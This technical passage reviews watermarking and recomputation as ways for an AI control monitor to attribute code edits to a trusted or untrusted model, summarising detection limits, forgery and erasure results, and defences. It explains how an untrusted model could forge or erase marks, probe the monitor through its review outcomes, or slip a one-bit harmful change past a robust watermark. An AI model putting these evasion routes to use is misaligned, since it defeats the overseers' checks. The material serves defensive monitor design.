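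Those figures are for ordinary sampling. Many servers save time by letting a small model draft several tokens, which the large model then accepts or replaces. The replacements follow different probabilities from the drafts, and most schemes mark them with a separate key. In the TextSeal2 tests, drafting reduced detection of 200-token answers from 89% to 50% for SynthID-Text and from 81% to 71% for TextSeal. TextSeal2, designed with this problem in mind, went from 91% to 89%. A monitor would need error rates measured on its own serving setup, because a change made only for speed can make the mark much harder to detect.

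A document can also contain the work of several authors. TextSeal searches for marked stretches within a longer text, and it found a block of 400 marked tokens in a document of 12,000. It failed when the 400 tokens were split into five pieces of about 80 each in a document of 8,000. If the trusted model corrects three lines of a function written by the untrusted model, the correction is almost certainly too short to detect.

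### Marking a model through an API

All the schemes above need the model's probabilities at each step, which companies that rent a model through an API often don't get. Bahri and Wieting's method only requires requesting text from the model. The company requests several short continuations of the same prompt, scores each with a secret key, keeps the highest-scoring one and repeats. An adjustment for duplicates keeps the output distortion-free, provided the scores of different token sequences are independent.

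The customer pays for the discarded continuations, and the watermark is weaker if the continuations are long. It also depends on entropy, because the key can't affect the text if the model gives the same continuation every time. Bahri and Wieting prove a minimum level of detection that rises with the length of the text and falls to zero as its entropy does.

Several parties can each add a watermark this way with their own keys and check for it independently, so a company could mark a rented model's output even if the provider already does.

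But the method works with any model, so its mark does not identify the model that produced the text. Keyed sampling in general has this limit because the watermark key, like a signing key, belongs to the software around the model. If a provider swaps the model behind the API, the mark stays the same.

Claremont Graduate University plans to use a watermark to show that students' assignments came from its own coding model. Mahesh Balan, from the university, describes the plan in a comment on Aaronson's 2026 blog post *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*. The model runs on the university's hardware, and students are supposed to use no other model for their assignments. Balan says that vLLM, a popular program for running models, can switch on Aaronson's scheme with one command-line option. The comment gives no results, and the assignments will presumably include a lot of code.

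### Marks that name the model

A watermark can also carry a message. Aaronson suggests that it could at least include which model wrote the text. With one trusted and one untrusted model, this takes a single bit, and giving each model its own key would also distinguish them. With many models or versions, a message is more practical than separate keys because the detector doesn't have to try every key.

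*QuantileMark* (Zhu, Huang and Wan, 2026) builds such a message into the random draw between 0 and 1 that picks each token. It divides this range into four equal bins, each standing for two bits of the message, and draws only from the bin that stands for the bits being sent. A key changes which bin stands for which bits at every step.

With the earlier probabilities, "return" covers 0 to 0.6, "raise" 0.6 to 0.9 and "pass" 0.9 to 1. To send the third bin, the software draws a number between 0.5 and 0.75, which gives "return" 40% of the time and "raise" 60%. A detector that sees "raise" can rule out the first two bins, and the last two are equally likely. The detector combines this evidence over many tokens.

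Zhu and colleagues embedded 24 bits in 300 tokens. On average, the detector read 98.9% of the bits correctly in continuations of web text and 95.0% in answers to questions. If the errors were independent, all 24 bits would be right in about 77% of the continuations and 29% of the answers. Naming one of 16 models takes only four bits, so a company could repeat them or add error correction to make the reading much more reliable.

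Older methods divide the vocabulary into groups, one for each possible value, and favour the group for the value being sent. This works badly when one token has a probability of, for example, 0.8. The value whose group contains that token is easy to send, but sending any other value forces the model to use unlikely tokens. QuantileMark gives each value an equal share of the probability. With four values, however, a token with probability 0.99 covers nearly all four shares, so it gives the detector almost no information.

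QuantileMark's detector also has to run the model over the text to reconstruct the intervals. An operator can do this with its own models, but anyone with that access could also try recomputing the output from its seed.

### How much a better scheme could do for commands

The weak results on short text raise the question of whether a cleverer watermark could fix them. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs*, derive the best result that any scheme can achieve. Let Q(x) be the probability that the model writes the complete output x, and α the highest false-positive rate the monitor will accept. A distortion-free watermark must then miss at least this share of the model's outputs:

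Σ_x max(Q(x) − α, 0)

The reason is that someone without the key could also write x. To keep the false positive rate at or below α, the detector can accept x under at most a share α of all possible keys. If the model writes x with probability greater than α, the detector must miss the excess.

Suppose the trusted model answers a request with "git push origin main" 95% of the time. At a false-positive rate of 1%, every distortion-free watermark will miss at least 94% of the model's answers. If the command has ten equally likely forms, the minimum miss rate is 90%. It reaches zero only when there are a hundred such forms, which is also true of any test that uses only the text. Changing the model's probabilities helps only a little, because shifting 10% of the probability to other outputs lowers the minimum miss rate by at most 10 percentage points.

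Slightly longer outputs leave more room for improvement. Ten tokens with two equally likely choices each make 1,024 possible texts. At a 1% false-positive rate, the lowest possible miss rate for such texts is zero, but Aaronson's scheme catches only one in seven watermarked texts. He and colleagues prove that a scheme can reach the minimum miss rate, but their construction works on whole outputs, and they note that it would need to be adapted for real models, which write token by token.

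*Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) similarly finds that some tasks with few acceptable answers, which seemed to have too little entropy for a watermark, have enough when whole outputs are considered. A scheme that chooses one token at a time can't use alternatives that would have needed a different beginning.

*Can We Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) constructs a watermark for long, predictable texts. Nobody can feasibly notice it without the key, and it survives random word substitutions. It needs one bit of entropy in a constant share of the tokens, whereas earlier schemes with comparable guarantees needed more entropy for larger vocabularies. The proof requires a long enough output and relies on a common but unproven kind of cryptographic assumption.

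Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, study textGrain, a scheme OpenAI introduced in October 2026. In textGrain, the key determines only a set share of each token's entropy, and the rest stays random. In an unedited text of n tokens, the basic form of textGrain becomes undetectable when the chance of choosing any token other than the most likely one falls below roughly 1/√n. For Aaronson's scheme with the best possible detector, the limit is roughly 1/n. For 10,000 tokens, these limits are about 1% and 0.01%. Adding up the scores reaches only the 1/√n limit in either scheme, so a better detector could help with long, highly predictable outputs, but not with a four-word command.

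### Code, and text copied from the prompt

People disagree about how much entropy code has. Aaronson thinks most code has plenty, because programmers can choose variable names and spacing and can write c=a+b or c=b+a. A commenter called VZ replied that models copy the conventions of existing code and most projects use formatting tools that remove any choice about spacing. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that code generally carries less of the watermark than other text, although code comments leave some room for it.

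The TextSeal2 tests suggest that watermarks in code can be detected, but not reliably. On 500 short Python problems, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, Sander and colleagues detected 55% of answers at 256 tokens with TextSeal2, 50% with SynthID-Text and 39% with TextSeal. These results are much better than the near-chance results for SynthID-Text on code in *Watermarks Without Verification*, where few samples were that long. Even TextSeal2 would still leave a monitor without proof for almost half of the trusted model's edits. Repetition in code also reduces the evidence available, because a detector should count a repeated sequence only once. In long reasoning about the Python problems, 34% of positions repeated an earlier sequence, compared with 16% for general questions.

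If much of the watermark is in the comments, it is also weak evidence of which model wrote the executable code, because an edit could combine comments from one model with code from another.

Low entropy is useful when the trusted model merely repeats an untrusted edit from its prompt. The model has almost no choice at each token, so the copy looks unmarked to the detector, whereas signing software would sign it. Similarly, Anthropic says that when Claude just corrects a text's grammar, only the corrections can carry the watermark. A translation carries the full watermark because Claude chooses every word. If the trusted model paraphrased the untrusted edit, the paraphrase would also carry the full watermark, even if it kept a harmful change.

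## What is proved about forging and erasing a watermark

The operators of a control system could watermark the trusted model's text and have the monitor accept only text with that mark. Or they could watermark the untrusted model's text and have the monitor flag any text with that mark for extra review.

If the monitor accepts only marked text, the danger is forgery, because an untrusted edit to the payment module that passes as marked would get the light check meant for the trusted model. Erasing the mark from one of the trusted model's edits would only cause an unnecessary review. If the monitor instead flags marked text, the danger is erasure, because an untrusted edit without its mark looks like anyone else's work. A forged mark would do little harm beyond sending a good edit to review.

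Accepting only marked text is safer than flagging marked text, because it sends text that is too short or predictable to hold a mark to review, while the flagging rule lets that text through.

Mathematical results also support the accept-only rule. Cryptographers have proved that some watermarks are infeasible to forge under standard assumptions. The best-known general result about erasure is that a strong enough attacker can always remove the watermark.

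### Forgery as a game

Cryptographers usually define security as a game that an attacker tries to win. The forgery game in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* goes roughly as follows:

1. The operator generates one key for marking text and another for checking it.
2. The forger sends prompts to the marked model and reads the answers. It can choose each prompt after seeing the earlier answers.
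3. The forger tests as many texts as it likes against the detector.
4. The forger submits one text. It wins if the detector accepts the text even though no passage of a set length in it is close to any answer the forger received.

Call the submitted text ζ and the set length ℓ. Let Φ(a, y) = 1 if passage a is close to some part of answer y, and 0 otherwise. The watermark is unforgeable if, for every efficient forger,

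Pr[the detector accepts ζ, and Φ(a, y) = 0 for every passage a of length ℓ in ζ and every answer y] ≤ negl(λ)

Here λ is the security parameter, which sets the length of the keys. An efficient forger is one whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial in λ, such as λ³, and negl(λ) is a probability that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in λ. Cryptographers call forgery computationally infeasible when every efficient forger's chance of success is at most negl(λ). An attacker who guessed a 128-bit key a billion times a second for a century would have about one chance in 10²⁰ of finding it. The guarantee does not cover a forger who has unlimited computing power or steals the marking key.

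Steps 2 and 3 let the forger study marked text and query the detector. Most earlier definitions gave that access only to an attacker trying to erase a mark.

Step 3 depends on the kind of watermark. If detection uses a secret key, the forger can submit texts and learn whether each one passes but never sees the key, whereas public verification gives the forger the checking key. Keeping the key secret may protect a monitor less than it seems to, because an untrusted model that can see which of its edits went through without review is in effect querying the detector. The operators would therefore need a watermark whose security proof holds even when the forger can make such queries.

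With public verification, as with a digital signature, someone who steals the monitor's key still can't mark text. In Aaronson's scheme they could, because the detector's key is also the marking key. However, a public checking key also helps someone trying to erase the mark, who can keep editing the text and testing it until the mark is gone. Public verification therefore seems better suited to the accept-only rule, and a secret detector to the flagging rule.

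The game does not count copying as forgery. If the untrusted model resubmits one of the trusted model's old edits word for word, the detector will correctly find the mark. Signed messages have the same problem, but a signed record can at least include a timestamp.

### Hiding a signature in the wording

Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, describe a watermark that anyone can check and only the key holder can make. It hides a digital signature in the text:

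1. The model writes a short opening passage in the ordinary way.
2. The software hashes the opening and signs the hash with a private key.
3. It scrambles the signature using a second hash of the opening, so that the bits look random.
4. The model writes a short block of text, and the software hashes the block to a single bit. If this matches the next bit of the scrambled signature, the software keeps the block. Otherwise the model writes the block again.
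5. The software repeats step 4 until the text contains the whole signature.

Step 4 uses rejection sampling, which means drawing samples until one meets a condition. Each bit takes two tries on average. To check a text, the detector hashes the same passages, reassembles the signature and verifies it with the public key.

The method needs several plausible ways to write each block. If the model has only one and it hashes to the wrong bit, trying again won't help. The software can therefore add an error-correcting code. In the tests, this raised the number of hidden bits from 328 to 360 and let the detector work despite two such failures.

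The proof against forgery shows that anyone who could forge the watermark could also forge the underlying signature. However, the signature covers only the opening of the output, so the theorem guarantees only that an accepted text shares a passage of that length with a genuine output. In the tests this length was 16 or 32 characters, and "return refund_amount" is 20 characters long, which exceeds the shorter setting. Fairoze and colleagues say that designers can require a longer overlap, but the signature is always embedded in text that comes after the text it covers, so some of the output remains unsigned.

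The watermark also needs a lot of text, since hiding one signature took about 1,000 tokens with the more compact settings and about 2,000 with the others. Detection is guaranteed only if an unbroken stretch twice the combined length of one opening and its signature survives unchanged. Few edits to a payment module would be that long. Fairoze and colleagues acknowledge that someone free to change the text can easily destroy the mark.

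They also tested whether the mark affects quality, using a small model that continued news articles. GPT-4 Turbo graded 250 continuations for each setting, and the average scores were between 27 and 40 out of 100 for both marked and unmarked text. The test did not include code, and scores varied so widely within each group that it could have missed a modest loss of quality.

### Signatures that tolerate small changes

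With an ordinary signature, changing a single bit of the signed passage invalidates the mark. In December 2025, Song and Shahabi conjectured that it was possible to construct a signature that tolerates some changes to the text. Two months later, they and Huijia Lin constructed one in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*.

A robust signature remains valid for any text close to the signed one. It relies on a property-preserving hash, whose digests a program can compare to check whether the original texts were close, even if an attacker chose the texts to cause a wrong result. SHA-256 digests only show whether two texts are identical. To make a robust signature, the software computes the property-preserving digest of a text, signs the digest in the ordinary way and keeps both the digest and its signature. The checker verifies the ordinary signature, then compares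 the signed digest with the digest of the text it received.

To watermark an output, the software divides it into blocks of equal length and hides a robust signature of each block in the block that follows. The detector tries every starting point, so it can find marked blocks in the middle of a longer document.

Suppose the detector looks for three blocks in a row. It will accept a text if all three are close to consecutive blocks of a genuine output. But if it accepts a text, the proof guarantees only that the first two are close to genuine blocks, because no later block contains the third one's signature. If the detector looks for more blocks, the last one still has no guarantee, but it is a smaller share of the total.

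In this construction, two blocks of bits are close if their Hamming distance, the number of positions at which they differ, is at most a set share of their length. The version with a secret detector tolerates a fixed share below a quarter. It assumes that a standard problem called learning parity with noise is hard, meaning that nobody can efficiently work out hidden bits from many sums of those bits if some of the sums are wrong. In the publicly verifiable version, the tolerated share shrinks towards zero as the blocks get longer, and the first part of each block must not change at all.

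The mark is detectable only in high-entropy text, but the method's protection against forgery does not depend on entropy. This suits an accept-only monitor, because predictable code may lack a detectable mark but won't make forgery easier.

The paper is purely theoretical and does not report how long the blocks would be in practice. A robust signature is longer than an ordinary one because it includes the digest, so each block would probably need more than 1,000 tokens with the hiding method of Fairoze and colleagues. The detector needs at least two blocks.

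### One changed character

If a watermark survives small edits, its detector must accept texts that differ slightly from anything the model wrote. These differences are usually harmless in prose, but in code a small difference can matter a great deal.

Suppose a marked block of the payment module has 10,000 bits and the detector tolerates changes to 1% of them. Somebody then changes "if refund < limit" to "if refund > limit". In ASCII, a standard encoding for text, this flips one bit, so it uses one of the 100 permitted changes. The program now approves the refunds it should refuse, and the mark still verifies. The proof remains correct because the forgery game does not count a block this close to a genuine one as a forgery.

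A formatting tool can break the mark with a harmless change. If it inserts one space early in the block, every later character moves along by one position, and many of the bits no longer match. Lin, Shahabi and Song expect that robust signatures could also work with edit distance, which counts insertions and deletions. This would help with the extra space, but the mark would still survive the harmful change of reversing the comparison.

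Judging closeness by meaning may be unreliable. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* describes an attempt in which researchers used neural networks to compare how alike two pictures looked. They found it easy to produce pictures that looked different but that the networks rated as close. A neural network used to check whether two programs do the same thing could well have the same weakness.

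The detector accepts any text that contains a genuine passage of at least the set length, whatever surrounds it. This helps a teacher check whether a student copied part of an essay from a model. But when a monitor checks a code edit that contains one such passage, the mark gives no evidence about where the new lines next to it came from.

Lin, Shahabi and Song partly address this with a version of their watermark that recovers the original text. The detector reconstructs all the genuine blocks except the last from the altered text and the checking key, without needing the model or the prompt. They prove that no efficient forger can make the detector return a passage the model never wrote. A monitor could compare the recovered blocks with the edited text and see that "<" had become ">". For code, this seems much more useful than a yes-or-no answer. But a monitor could also get the exact original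 from a stored copy, if one exists.

### The ledger behind the watermark

In their December 2025 paper, Song and Shahabi treat such a stored copy, which they call a ledger, as the ideal that a watermark approximates. They call a watermark faithful if its detector, which has only the text and a key, almost always gives the same answer as their attribution rule applied to the full ledger. Forgers try to make the detector accept text that the rule rejects, and erasers try to make it reject text that the rule accepts.

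Song and Shahabi show that one design, based on error-correcting codes whose output looks random, is faithful for a toy model that outputs only coin flips. For real language models, the watermark still survives small changes to the text, but an attacker can get the detector to accept text that is further from any genuine output than the rule allows. They therefore suggest a looser goal with two rules, one stricter than the other. The detector must accept all text that satisfies the stricter rule and reject all text that fails the more lenient one, but it may accept or reject anything in between.

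They give three reasons why a provider might not want to keep a ledger. Stored prompts may contain private data, which brings legal duties. Some services for businesses promise not to store prompts. For the public to check texts against the ledger, the provider has to share a record that keeps growing.

Most of these reasons concern providers with outside customers. A company that runs both models on its own code can usually keep the ledger, so a watermark would only approximate a record it already has. The ledger is also better evidence. It works even for a four-word command because it doesn't depend on entropy. It contains the exact text, which makes a reversed comparison easy to find, and the prompt, which the monitor needs to recognise a repeated edit. The main risk is that anyone who can write to the ledger can add false entries, so the untrusted model must not have write access.

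The monitor also has to look up the request, not just the text. The command "git push origin main" may appear in the trusted model's ledger hundreds of times, but this doesn't show that the trusted model wrote the copy now waiting to run. Song and Shahabi's rule would avoid this mistake only by leaving such commands without an author. If the ledger gives each request its own number, and the software that collects the answers attaches that number to each command, the monitor can check whether the trusted model gave this answer to this request.

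A watermark could still help with text that has lost its request number, such as a function that someone copied into another repository. The company could instead search the ledger for similar text, but a match would only show that the trusted model had once written something like it.

### Hiding a mark and removing it

An untrusted model might behave differently if it knew that its text was marked, so the flagging rule works best with a mark that the model can't notice. In *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (2024), Christ, Gunn and Zamir proved that such marks are possible. In their game, an observer sends prompts to a model that is either marked or unmarked and tries to work out which it is. The observer can choose each prompt after reading the earlier answers. The watermark is undetectable if, for every efficient observer,

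|Pr[the observer says "marked" when the model is marked] − Pr[the observer says "marked" when the model is unmarked]| ≤ negl(λ)

Undetectability is a stronger property than being distortion-free one token at a time. An observer could notice the mark in Aaronson's scheme by asking a question twice and getting the same answer, but repeating a question would not reveal an undetectable watermark.

The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. As with other watermarks, detection also requires enough entropy in the text.

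The guarantee has two gaps for an untrusted model. The observer in the game cannot query the detector, so the proof does not cover a model that can see which of its outputs the monitor flags. Rewording can also remove the mark from text, even if nobody knew it was there.

Zhang, Barak and colleagues (2024) proved, under two assumptions, that no watermark can survive every attack that preserves the quality of the text. The attacker must be able to judge whether a text is still a good answer, and to make changes that often keep it good and, if repeated, eventually produce very different good answers. The attacker doesn't need the key. Fairoze and colleagues report that the attack worked in practice against a range of secret-key watermarks and took little computation.

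These assumptions seem reasonable for prose and longer code. A short command may have too few good alternatives for the theorem to apply, but it also has too little entropy to carry a mark. The attacker needs a way to change the text without marking it again, since a model whose sampling software marks everything it writes will normally mark its own rewordings too. If the trusted model rewrites the untrusted model's work, the mark could disappear without any attack.

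Fairoze and colleagues avoid the impossibility theorem by guaranteeing detection only if enough of the original text survives. This weaker guarantee is acceptable under the accept-only rule, where erasing the mark only triggers a review, but it gives a flagging monitor little protection.

Another response is to assume that the attacker knows less. In *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and colleagues consider an attacker who has the model's weights and can therefore turn off any keyed sampling by replacing the sampling software. They put the mark in the weights instead. They add a small random number to each token's bias, a constant that forms part of the token's score, so tokens with positive numbers appear slightly more often. The random numbers are the key, and the detector adds up the numbers for each different token in a text. The expected total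 is zero for ordinary text, and marked text tends to have a higher total.

In their removal game, the attacker receives the marked model and must return an unmarked one of acceptable quality. They prove that this is infeasible if the original biases look to the attacker like random values from a normal distribution centred on the marked ones. If the vocabulary has n tokens and these values have standard deviation ε, adding the mark moves the biases a distance of about ε√n. Removing it means moving them at least about εn/√(log n), which is nearly √n times as far and does much more damage to the model's quality.

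In tests on two models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, Christ and colleagues reliably detected the watermark in answers of about 300 tokens. Their strongest attack cut the detection rate to 50% only when it also cut the quality score to 0 out of 100. These results cover only the attacks they tried, and the proof for detection from text covers only attackers who change nothing except the biases.

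The uncertainty assumption is necessary because an attacker who knew enough about good text could ignore the marked model and train a new one. The assumption also makes the result less relevant to a monitor. The proof covers attackers who alter the model, but the untrusted model's text could also lose its mark when another model or a person rewrites it.

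## Experiments on forged and erased watermarks

Simple watermarks such as green lists have not been proven to resist forgery, so the evidence about them comes from experiments. *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (Carmona, Irureta and colleagues, 2026) compared nine watermarks on two small language models, OPT-1.3B and Mistral-7B. The attacker knows how each watermark works and can read marked text, but doesn't have the key and cannot query the detector.

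To measure forgery, the researchers produced 600 forged texts of 200 tokens for each attack and counted how many the detector accepted. They set the detector to a false-positive rate of 5%, so a forger who had learned nothing about the watermark should pass about 5% of the time.

To measure erasure, they edited 200 marked and 200 unmarked texts and checked how well the detector could still tell them apart. Their measure was the AUROC, the chance that a random marked text scores higher than a random unmarked one. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. The share of the signal erased is

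1 − (AUROC_after − 0.5) / (AUROC_before − 0.5)

If the detector was perfect before the edits, losing 66% of the signal lowers its AUROC from 1 to 0.67, which does not mean that it misses 66% of the texts.

The table gives the result of the most successful attack in each case, first for OPT-1.3B and then for Mistral-7B. KGW-1 and KGW-4 are versions of the green-list scheme by Kirchenbauer and colleagues.

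| Watermark | What the key depends on | Forgeries accepted | Signal erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID | last few tokens | 6%, 9% | 66%, 68% |
| DiPmark | last few tokens | 9%, 8% | 91%, 92% |
| KGW-4 | last few tokens | 5%, 7% | 93%, 80% |
| KGW-1 | previous token | 94%, 90% | 37%, 41% |
| SIR | meaning of the preceding text | 87%, 94% | 25%, 22% |
| Unigram | nothing (one fixed list) | 100%, 100% | 15%, 18% |
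| SemStamp | meaning of the sentence | 96%, 97% | 100%, not tested |
| k-SemStamp | meaning of the sentence | 97%, 99% | 100%, not tested |
| KeyedLex | grammar of the previous sentence | 33%, 56% | 53%, 60% |

### Why resisting one attack invites the other

A forger without the key has to learn from marked text which words the watermark favours. Unigram uses the same list of favoured words everywhere, so every marked text gives the forger more evidence about that list. If the list instead depends on the last few tokens, the forger sees almost nothing of each list, because the same few tokens seldom recur.

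Rewording has the opposite effect, because the detector needs the original tokens to work out which words the key favoured. Suppose somebody replaces 20% of a text's tokens at random. A token is still useful as evidence only if it survives along with every token its key depends on. With a fixed list, 80% of the tokens remain useful. The share falls to 0.8² = 64% if the key depends on one preceding token, and to 0.8⁵, or about 33%, if it depends on four.

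SIR derives its key from the text's meaning, which rewording changes little. But similar meanings recur often enough for a forger to learn the lists. SemStamp and k-SemStamp failed both tests. A forger can easily learn the few regions into which they divide meanings, and one light edit removed their whole signal.

*RLSpoofer* (Huang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) is an exception to this pattern. Against a keyed-sampling watermark whose key depends on eight tokens, its forgeries succeeded in 62% of 500-token texts, compared with about 6% for earlier methods. However, a forger trained on a different watermark also succeeded 47% of the time, so much of this success may not come from learning the key.

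### KeyedLex

Carmona and colleagues designed KeyedLex to do reasonably well on both tests. It has four secret green lists. To choose the list for the next sentence, the software calculates what share of the current sentence's words belongs to each of 13 word classes. "The cat sat on the mat" is one third nouns, one third determiners, one sixth verbs and one sixth prepositions. "The dog lay on the rug" has the same shares, so the software chooses the same list. Replacing words with synonyms usually leaves the shares unchanged.

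The detector tries all four lists on every sentence. If g of the sentence's n tokens are on a list, the score for that list is

λ = g ln(p₁/γ) + (n − g) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − γ))

Here γ is the share of the vocabulary on the list, and p₁ is the expected share of listed tokens in a sentence written using that list. If γ = 0.5 and p₁ = 0.7, a 20-token sentence with 15 tokens on the list scores about 2.5, so its words are about 12 times as likely if the software used that list as if it used no list. With only 10 on the list, the score is about −1.7. The detector combines the four scores, giving more weight to the list that the sentence's grammar indicates. It then leaves out the 40% of sentences with the lowest scores, since an attacker may have edited them.

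For surviving rewording, trying every list seems to matter more than taking the key from grammar. In a test on OPT-1.3B, KeyedLex kept 62% of its signal after rewording. It kept 39% when Carmona and colleagues took the key from the previous sentence's words instead of its grammar, and 58% when the detector then ignored the key and treated all four lists equally. Scoring whole sentences helps against forgery, since forgers passed 30% of the time with whole sentences and 54% with blocks of 20 tokens.

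Even with the secret lists, a forger passed only 56% of the time on OPT-1.3B, so the low forgery rate may be partly due to the forger using its information poorly. Without an attack, KeyedLex's detector found only 87.5% of marked texts from OPT-1.3B at a 1% false-positive rate, while SynthID's found all of them.

### Models that learn the mark

An untrusted model might also acquire the trusted model's mark through training. If it trains on enough marked text, it can learn the same word preferences and write marked text with ordinary sampling.

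Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, trained Llama 2 7B on 640,000 watermarked samples from the same model. They reported p-values, the chance that unmarked text would score at least as high. The median p-value for unmarked text is 0.5. With Aaronson's scheme, the median for the trained model's 200-token outputs was 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ when the key depended on two preceding tokens, 0.006 with three and 0.3 with four. A monitor with a false-positive rate of 1% would therefore accept more than half of the outputs as watermarked when the key depended on two or three tokens.

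More training on marked text strengthened the learned marks, with no sign of levelling off, but further training on ordinary text removed them. In another test, Gu and colleagues trained a less cautious chat model on marked answers from a model that refused harmful requests. The new model answered 71% of harmful requests, and those answers had a median p-value of 0.002 on the watermark test. Gu and colleagues concluded that nobody should use watermarks to attribute text to a specific model. A monitor that accepts only marked text relies on this kind of attribution.

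Carmona and colleagues ran a similar test with 10,000 marked texts. For SynthID, the trained model's outputs passed as marked 5% of the time on OPT-1.3B and 9% on Mistral-7B. The rates were 22% and 56% for KeyedLex, 57% and 83% for KGW-1, and 97% and 100% for Unigram. SynthID's key again seems to change too often for a model to learn it well.

A watermark key that depends on three tokens can still leave a faint trace in a model trained on marked text. Sander and colleagues trained a small model on about 2,000 reasoning texts marked with such keys, and later detected the marks of Aaronson's scheme, SynthID and TextSeal in it. Detection required access to the model and 1.4 to 2.2 million pooled tokens, so the result doesn't show that any single output would pass as marked.

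The test in *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) needs only about a million tokens of the suspect model's text. It calculates how training on that text would change a small reference model, then checks whether the change is closer to the effect of text marked with the real key than to that of text marked with 999 other keys. The researchers tried it on 1,200 trained models for each kind of key, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It flagged 79% of the models when the key depended on one token and 45% when it depended on three. An older test that counts favoured tokens flagged 29% and 1.3%.

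A company could use a test like this to check whether its untrusted model has learned the trusted model's mark, although a negative result would be weak evidence that it has not. With three-token keys, the test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training text was marked. It also flagged at most 5% of models trained on mathematics when Chang and colleagues tested them on code at a false-positive rate of 1%. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports confident detection with 5% of the training text marked, so the minimum share of marked text needed probably depends on the watermark and the test.

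All of these experiments changed the model's weights, so they don't show whether a model could learn a watermark just by reading the trusted model's edits in its prompt.

### Choosing among several keys

*Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (Aremu, Hussein and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence that works with existing watermarks. The operator keeps several secret keys and watermarks each answer with one chosen at random. The detector tries every key and accepts a text as genuine only if exactly one matches. A forger who learns from many answers tends to imitate a mixture of the keys, so the forged text often matches more than one.

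With more keys, unmarked text is more likely to pass at least one test by accident, so each test has to be stricter. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 1% with four keys, the rate for each key must be 1 − 0.99^(1/4), or about 0.25%. This raises the required z-score from about 2.3 to 2.8.

If a forged text triggers each of r keys independently with probability p, the chance that it triggers exactly one is

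r p (1 − p)^(r − 1) ≤ (1 − 1/r)^(r − 1)

The limit is 50% for two keys and 42% for four, and it never falls below about 37% no matter how many keys the operator adds. The limit holds however many marked texts the forger has read, but only if the forger can't sort them by key and the detector's results for different keys are independent.

The measured rates were well below this limit. Aremu and colleagues tested four green-list schemes on 800-token answers, counting a forgery as successful only if the detector accepted it and its content was harmful. Forgeries succeeded in 64 to 87% of attempts with one key and 15 to 26% with four. For models trained to imitate the watermark, the rate fell from 82% to 6% on one set of harmful requests and from 74% to 1% on another.

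Using several keys and requiring exactly one to match both made forgery less successful. In a test with a larger model, forgers succeeded 75% of the time against one key. With four keys, they succeeded 51% of the time if the detector accepted any match, and 21% if it required exactly one.

The defence has minor drawbacks. With four keys, the detector rejected 3% of genuine texts, and each added key makes checking slower. A text that combines parts of several genuine answers can also contain watermarks from two keys and be rejected. This could be a nuisance for a coding agent, which may build one edit from several of the trusted model's answers.

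The extra keys made almost no difference to erasure. A standard rewording program removed the fixed-list mark from 13% of texts with one key and 11% with four. A stronger program removed it from 94% with one key and 93% with four.

The defence is also much weaker if the forger can tell which texts share a key. Forgers who learned from labelled examples succeeded up to 65% of the time. Others grouped the texts without labels and reached 62% against the fixed list. This makes it harder to combine a fixed list's resistance to rewording with the protection of several keys.

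It also doesn't help against someone who makes a small harmful change to a genuine text, because the original key's watermark is still there. *DualGuard* (2025) tested this kind of forgery and found that a standard green-list watermark had an average AUROC of 0.93 on reworded text but 0.50, no better than guessing, on malicious changes. DualGuard's own watermark, which takes the content into account, averaged 0.94 across both tests.

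### What this means for a monitor

Carmona and colleagues rank each watermark by the worse of its two results, forgery and erasure, which puts KeyedLex first. This makes sense for a public provider that worries about both attacks. SynthID looks better for a monitor that accepts only marked text, because forgers did little better than chance against it. Unigram looks better for a monitor that flags marked text, because it kept the most signal after attempts to erase it.

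Even forgery at chance level succeeds too often at these settings. At a false-positive rate of 5%, an untrusted model with 14 independent attempts has a better than even chance of getting at least one accepted. An operator would want a much lower false-positive rate and would have to measure forgery again at that rate.

The case for flagging is weaker. Losing 15% of the signal could leave Unigram with an AUROC of about 0.93. At that AUROC, if the scores of marked and unmarked texts follow normal distributions with the same spread, the detector would miss about a third of the reworded texts even at a 5% false-positive rate. The stronger rewording program used by Aremu and colleagues did far more damage.

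It is unclear how well these rates would apply to a real control system. The forgery tests used models of at most 13 billion parameters and included no code. Carmona and colleagues used only English text, and they tested the released version of SynthID because the versions that OpenAI and Anthropic use are not public. Sander and colleagues note that modern reasoning models have little entropy, which would probably weaken the watermark even without an attack.

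The forgers were also outsiders, without the feedback that an untrusted model might get from the monitor's decisions. But they could train their own models or run their own sampling software, whereas an untrusted model may control only the text it writes. The published rates could therefore be too high or too low for a monitor's purposes.

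## Experiments that recompute an output to check which model made it

An operator that has the trusted model's weights can check an output by running the model again, whereas a watermark detector has only the text and a key. If the serving software recorded the prompt, the seed and every token of the payment edit, a verifier program can feed the prompt and the finished edit into the trusted model. At each position, the model computes probabilities for the next token, given the recorded tokens before it. The verifier then uses the recorded seed to choose a token from those probabilities and compares it with the recorded token.

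Checking the edit this way takes less time than writing it again, because a model writes one token at a time but can process a finished text in parallel. According to Karvonen and colleagues, parallel processing is often three to five times faster.

### Why identical runs differ

With exact arithmetic, the verifier could require every token to match, but real servers are less predictable. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test that gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The temperature was 0, so the answers should have been identical, but the model produced 80 different ones. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

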